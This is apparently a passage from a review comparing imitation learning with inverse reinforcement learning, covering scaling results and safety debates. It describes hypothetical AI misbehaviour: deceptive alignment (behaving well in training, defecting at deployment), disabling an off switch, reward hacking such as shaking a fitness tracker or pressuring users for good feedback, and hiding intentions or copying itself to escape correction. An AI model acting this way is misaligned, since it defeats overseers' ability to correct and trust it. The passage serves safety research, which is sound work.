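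Even the trillion-parameter model was trained partly by imitation, with its own solutions as the demonstrations. After the first stage of practice, Tang and colleagues took the model's shortest correct solution to each problem, had the model cut redundant steps, and trained the original pretrained model to copy the results. This raised accuracy on AIME 2026 from 84.2 to 88.1 percent, and further practice raised it to 92.5 percent. The demonstrations were better than the model's usual output because they came only from solutions that had been checked for correctness.

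#### The imitation that comes first

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, but R1-Zero and Ring-Zero started from models that had already learned to imitate a huge amount of human text. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning, as well as some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Tang and colleagues argue that the pretrained model's knowledge is a rigid upper bound, so reinforcement learning can't invent a proof technique that is missing from the pretraining data. AlphaGo Zero's success suggests this is probably too strong as a general rule, but nobody has yet taught a language model to reason without pretraining on human text.

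*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of model size from the effect of pretraining data. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning (RL) to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 percent, though some runs failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did as well as the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, when the fine-tuning used one worked solution per problem.

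On harder competition problems, practice alone did worse than SFT. Using a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, raised scores before and after practice but did not increase the gain from practice. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain much larger, and practice then matched SFT. In this experiment, the model needed fewer demonstrations because it had already imitated more relevant text in pretraining, while model size made little difference to that need.

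Increasing the number of worked solutions per problem from one to about 23 also changed the result: SFT then beat practice on the chance of getting at least one right answer in 8 or 32 attempts. The varied solutions apparently taught the model approaches it didn't find for itself. Among the methods that used a single solution per problem, one that averaged the updates from SFT and reinforcement learning at every step did best on 32 attempts.

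The results of Tang and colleagues and those of Bansal and colleagues don't necessarily conflict. Ring-Zero's comparison uses final scores, which partly reflect how good each model was at the start, while Bansal and colleagues measured the gain from practice in models hundreds of times smaller. Both studies used rewards based on known answers, so neither shows how size affects learning from an inferred reward.

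### Copying also improves with size

If larger systems improved only at practice and at judging, the case for copying would weaken as they grew. But they also get better at copying. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) trained cloned policies of many sizes on Atari games and on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. With the best choice of model size and data for each computing budget $C$, the cloning loss followed

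$$L(C)=L_\infty+a\,C^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of computation removes. Lower loss generally meant higher scores in the game, so larger budgets narrowed the gap between learner and expert. The formula also fits the idea of a ceiling, since more computation brings a copy closer to the expert but gives it no reason to go further.

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) found similar power laws for imitation, but the constants depended heavily on the task, the architecture and how the system turns images into tokens. A developer therefore can't assume that the best model size for one task suits another.

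A larger model can also get more from the same demonstrations. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) trained policies with 4, 25 and 103 million parameters to play part of a video game from its images, using 300 recorded runs. The two smaller policies failed much more often than the largest. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), agents in a simulated playhouse did better with more data and with more parameters, both on scripted tasks and in human evaluations. The loss on held-out demonstrations hardly differed between model sizes, so it did not reveal the larger models' better performance.

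A larger learner can therefore need fewer demonstrations and still benefit more from the ones it has. None of these scaling studies trained an IRL method on the same recordings, so they can't show which approach gains more from size. RARO's comparison with SFT covers three model sizes, but the largest is less than five times the smallest. RARO's lead grows with size, but this may be partly because the larger models gained more from being allowed to reason.

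## Arguments about safety: copying people or optimising an inferred reward

When a system could do serious damage, a developer may choose the method less likely to lead to disaster, even if it performs worse on every benchmark. Researchers disagree about whether imitation or IRL is safer. Stuart Russell, who posed the IRL problem with Ng in 2000, has argued that machines should learn people's goals from their behaviour and stay uncertain about those goals. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that a system trained only to copy people is probably safe in a way that a reward-maximising system is not.

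### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell argues that any system with a fixed objective is dangerous. If the objective is slightly wrong, the system has a reason to stop people from correcting it, because the correction would lower its score. He proposes leaving the objective open instead. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a version of this proposal in which the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

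*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, also called an assistance game, expresses this idea mathematically. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes it as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't initially know what that reward is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that ordinary IRL assumes the expert acts in isolation. In the cooperative version, people can choose their actions to teach the robot, and the robot can interpret those actions as lessons. For instance, a driving instructor might slow down early for a school so that the robot notices it.

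Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell used the same idea to study whether a robot would let people switch it off. The robot has a plan and can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to a person, who either allows the plan or switches the robot off. Let $U$ be the plan's value to the person, which the robot doesn't know, and let being off be worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, then

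$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big]\ \ge\ \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big).$$

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do by itself. Suppose the robot believes the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while deferring is worth 6, because the person stops the plan whenever it is bad.

Real people make mistakes, though. If the plan is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, and the person misjudges a fraction $e$ of plans, deferring is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p-1)$. Deferring is better only if

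$$e<1-p.$$

The robot should defer to the person only if it expects them to be wrong less often than it would be. A robot that is 60 percent sure of its plan can defer to a person who errs on almost 40 percent of decisions, but one that is 99 percent sure should defer only if the person errs on less than 1 percent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that if the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide.

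This argument favours preserving uncertainty about the reward, which most IRL methods don't do. GAIL, AIRL and RARO each train the policy to maximise a single score that gives it no incentive to accept correction. To get the benefit Russell describes, a developer would have to consider many possible rewards and train a policy that accounts for all of them. This is hard to compute, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits AssistanceZero with being the first method to do it at scale, in a Minecraft environment with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

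Even then, the uncertainty may not last. If the robot's model of human error is wrong, more observations can make it confident in the wrong reward, and a confident robot has little reason to defer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that assistance games assume each person has a utility function for the robot to estimate. If some human values are incommensurable, no such function exists, and a robot that is uncertain only about which function a person has can't account for this.

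Copying has its own safety problem because it preserves human mistakes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) imagine systems trained on expert answers from earlier times. One trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, and one trained 1,000 years ago in theistic terms. Neither could have moved beyond those ideas without testing them against the world. IRL has an advantage here only if the learner can distinguish people's mistakes from their goals, and it can't do that from behaviour alone.

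### Why a good copy of a person should be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider whether an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They mainly argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation, easy to tell from a person. Training an imitator pushes it towards being indistinguishable from people, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a system towards the highest score, whether or not any person would act that way.

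The argument is about supervised learning, so it covers behavioural cloning but not IRL in general. Adversarial imitation also trains the learner to be indistinguishable from the expert, but until that succeeds, the policy is being trained to maximise the score given by an imperfect classifier.

Cohen and Hutter reconstruct six objections and answer each one. Most involve part of the network starting to pursue its own goals.

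#### Might the copy plan better than the person?

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that because people plan, a network that imitates them well should learn to plan in a similar way, but probably not an identical one. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the network learns to plan without that limit. Unlimited planning may even be simpler to describe, and it could lead a system to seek power as a means to its goals. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters and noted that small errors in imitation may be harmless.

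Cohen and Hutter reply that people don't behave as they would if their planning were unlimited. Someone may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but nobody has taken over the world to make sure the paper turned out well. The training data therefore count against the theory that people plan optimally, and a system capable of taking over the world should be able to notice this. The theory might fit a few situations in which people happened to act optimally, but a model that plans optimally in those situations and like a human most of the time would be oddly complicated.

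#### Might the copy only pretend?

Another objection adapts a 2019 argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about *deceptive alignment*. Suppose training produces a network containing a goal-directed part, or subagent. The subagent works out that it is in training, and that training will alter it if it predicts human actions badly. It therefore predicts them well until deployment, then pursues its own goal. During training, this network would look the same as an honest imitator.

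Cohen and Hutter have two main replies. The first is that the subagent would need beliefs that its task gives it no reason to form. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that its later outputs will affect the outside world. To predict what a person will do next, it can treat the computation as its entire environment, which ends once the prediction is complete.

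Their second reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent. A deceptive network still needs a part that works out what a human would do. Throughout training, the subagent only approves that part's answer, and a fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should find better uses for the subagent's parameters. The subagent can't prevent this, because doing anything else would make the predictions worse and cause larger changes. Cohen and Hutter admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and becomes more complicated when the two parts share parameters.

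#### Plans that nobody carries out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, raises two objections. The first is that a system able to simulate human means-end reasoning must itself be capable of it, and might use it to gain control over people. Cohen and Hutter answer that reasoning about a plan doesn't carry it out. If the network simulates someone planning to manufacture computers, the simulation may contain emails to suppliers, but no part of the network sends them. If a developer connects the model's output to an email account, the messages have real effects, so safety again depends on whether the output resembles what a person would write.

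Yudkowsky's other objection is that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that the part of the system making those decisions may seek more resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that these decisions have never had a visible effect outside the computation. A model of the world in which they have no such effect is simpler and fits all the evidence, so that part of the system has no reason to look for resources outside.

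The other two objections are more exotic. The first comes from a short story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to believe that it is a character in a tale about a superintelligence and acts out the plot. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation of a human-written story wouldn't contain a working plan. The second comes from Christiano, who suggested, without calling it likely, that a predictor might explain its data as a broadcast from aliens who then insert harmful "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter answer that the same data always have a simpler explanation without the aliens.

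### What the critics dispute

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, a critic named Matthew accepted Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but not their main argument. He argued that people have never controlled all of humanity because they weren't able to, so history provides no evidence of what they would do if they could. A defender of the paper replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they could threaten humanity, and that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too. Matthew thought the gradual pace was again due to a lack of ability. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance.

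Matthew himself thinks imitators are safe because they probably won't be very powerful, but he considers this a poor basis for safety in the long run. His objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, since even people who would seize power rarely want everyone else dead. But an imitator could copy a tyrant, and Cohen and Hutter's argument does little to rule out permanent tyranny, which would be terrible even without extinction.

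Krueger has also responded to the argument that the data would eliminate unlimited planning. He called the argument very good, but suggested that a neural network might learn the general idea of planning in a single step and the human limits on it only later. In between, there could be a dangerous period in which the network plans without those limits. The danger would depend on what the network can affect during that period. A model that controls real tools during training has many more ways to act on a plan than one that only predicts recorded text.

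### A learned reward is a supervisor

Christiano has a different objection to IRL. If the inferred reward is a function of behaviour, it scores what the system did, as a human supervisor would, so it has the same weaknesses as direct supervision.

One of his examples is a system that has to draw an original picture, but copies an existing one and changes some details. Making the copy requires only one source picture, whereas checking that a picture is original could mean comparing it with every existing picture. The generation-verification gap is usually a reason to learn a reward, because checking an output is easier than producing it, but here checking is harder. Even a supervisor more intelligent than the system may miss the copying, because the system has information about how it made the picture that the supervisor lacks.

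The developer could let the supervisor see which pictures the system looked at, but this doesn't help if the system memorised the source during training. Training the system to explain its work is difficult too, because an honest explanation may lower its score. In adversarial imitation, the classifier can't have access to the system's internal workings, because they would reveal which picture came from the system and which from the expert. Cloning trains the system to make the expert's own pictures more probable, so there is no judge to deceive, although the system can still reproduce pictures it has memorised.

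Christiano's other objection is that a learner can infer little from an expert's behaviour about situations far from the expert's own. The learner could ask people about those situations, but learning from the answers requires modelling how people's statements relate to their goals, which is much more complicated than fitting a reward to behaviour.

A reward that scores possible states of the world, instead of behaviour, might avoid the problem of the deceived supervisor. But this approach seems to require a system that plans with an explicit model of the world, and such systems may not be the most effective. Without a solution, Christiano considers direct supervision more promising than IRL, though he thinks IRL could still help a system predict what its supervisor will approve of.

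### Why a slightly wrong reward can be worse than a slightly wrong copy

A mistake in an inferred reward can do much more harm than a mistake in a copied policy, which does harm in proportion to how often the policy makes it. Optimising the reward selects whatever behaviour scores highest, even if it scores highly only because the reward is wrong.

Suppose a cloned taxi policy proposes routes whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, except that one proposal in a thousand uses a railway crossing with a broken barrier and is worth −100. An inferred reward scores the ordinary routes correctly but gives the crossing route 20, because it is short and no demonstration shows drivers choosing to avoid the crossing. The policy proposes several routes, and the taxi takes the one with the highest inferred score.

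| Routes proposed | Chance of using the crossing | Average inferred score | Average true score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.9 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16.3 | −59.6 |

With one proposal, the taxi follows the copied policy, and the crossing lowers its score by about 0.1 points on average. Choosing among ten routes clearly improves on copying. With 100 or more, the inferred score keeps rising while the true score collapses. This is *over-optimisation*, and a developer who monitors only the inferred score would think the taxi was still improving. The collapse depends on the inferred reward being badly wrong about routes the policy can propose. If the crossing were merely slow, with a true value of 0, heavy optimisation would waste time but wouldn't be dangerous.

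Over-optimisation happens in practice too, as in the oyster abstracts that Bou and colleagues got from a fixed judge. The usual penalty for moving away from an imitator doesn't reliably prevent it, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Russell, shows why. Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't be sure of this and gives it a probability of 0.001. The imitator is very close to people in one direction:

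$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=-\log 0.999\approx 0.001.$$

A policy that always takes the action diverges infinitely from people, but the penalty measures only its divergence from the imitator, which is $\log 1000\approx 6.9$, so a large enough reward outweighs it. The paper proves that when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor, the limit on divergence must be fairly tight to prevent the agent from getting close to the maximum reward. Developers can relax the limit only extremely slowly as training data grows. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody yet knows how to compute it efficiently.

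### Correcting the reward during training

Developers can also keep updating the reward. In the taxi example, a single trip over the crossing could reveal the error, and the next version of the reward could give that route a low score. Adversarial imitation makes such corrections automatically, but only after the policy has shown a fault that the classifier can detect. This delay hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real road the first trip over the crossing may end in a collision.

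Silver and Sutton rely on this kind of correction for much more powerful systems. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. A neural network trained on the user's feedback would select and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. If an agent started to turn the world's resources into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it got far. Silver and Sutton say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting independently for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

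Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks the safety plan would fail. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent can increase it by pressuring the user to give good feedback. Byrnes argues that every reward the network could select would be dangerous under strong enough optimisation, so choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

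Byrnes also doubts that developers can keep correcting rewards by trial and error. At present they train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He expects this to work for some time. But an agent that plans well enough would treat the next correction as another obstacle, and might hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer to avoid it.

Silver and Sutton's rewards don't come from demonstrations, but the objection applies to inferred rewards too. Byrnes thinks that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward may change how an agent exploits it without preventing the exploitation. An agent gains by controlling feedback that serves as its reward, so cooperative IRL tries to avoid this by treating feedback as evidence about a reward the agent doesn't know. Controlling the feedback would then only destroy useful information. This protection depends on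 the agent having a good model of how people's feedback relates to what they want, so it doesn't make the problem of human error any easier.

#### Does reinforcement learning erase what imitation taught?

Byrnes considers language models safer than the agents Silver and Sutton describe because pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that learns to predict the letter "a" in some context also outputs "a" there, without needing a motive. Its habits therefore come from people, and if it seems kind, that is some evidence that it isn't secretly indifferent.

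A reinforcement learning agent can learn what people want without coming to care about it. Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue without wanting some too. An IRL system could likewise infer people's goals correctly and still not pursue them. The developer has to make the inferred reward the system's objective and check that training has had that effect.

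In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) extends this to systems far more capable than people. He argues that imitation alone can't take a system arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge, so developers will add or switch to methods that choose actions for their consequences. He expects these methods to produce ruthless behaviour unless someone finds a way to prevent it. On this view, even if Cohen and Hutter are right about imitators, it would make little difference in the end because developers would move on to other methods.

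A commenter objected that a model built by imitation might keep human-like goals even after a lot of reinforcement learning. People invent new things without being ruthless, so a system that imitated how they invent might do the same. Byrnes replied that if the system made discoveries on its own for long enough, the influence of the original human data would fade, and whatever process selected the new ideas would come to dominate.

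Byrnes's account also depends on the claim that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gains from reinforcement learning, unless the training mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If reinforcement learning already contributes a lot, the behaviour of current models is better evidence about the risk than he allows. He does think reinforcement learning has brought a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour.

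### What experiments could settle

Cohen and Hutter, Krueger, and Byrnes argue mainly from how the algorithms work, and none reports an experiment of their own. Few studies test these safety arguments directly, but several of the disagreements are empirical. To test Krueger's worry, researchers could save copies of an imitator throughout training and put each one in simulated situations where human planning and unlimited planning lead to different actions. To test whether reinforcement learning erodes human-like restraint, they could apply increasing amounts of it to the same pretrained model and look for changes in how the model behaves in situations the reward doesn't cover.

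Over-optimisation is the easiest to study. Researchers could give cloning and IRL the same demonstrations of a simulated task, hide the true reward from both, and then optimise the inferred reward increasingly hard. This would show how far that reward can be optimised before the IRL policy scores worse than the clone on the true reward. Repeating the test with larger models, and with a reward that developers update during training, would show whether that limit rises or falls.

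Such tests would be less informative about systems that can tell they are being tested. If Byrnes is right that a capable agent would hide its intentions until it could act on them, good behaviour in the laboratory would be weak evidence of safety. Other disagreements aren't empirical, such as whether a machine that is only as trustworthy as a powerful human being is safe enough to build.
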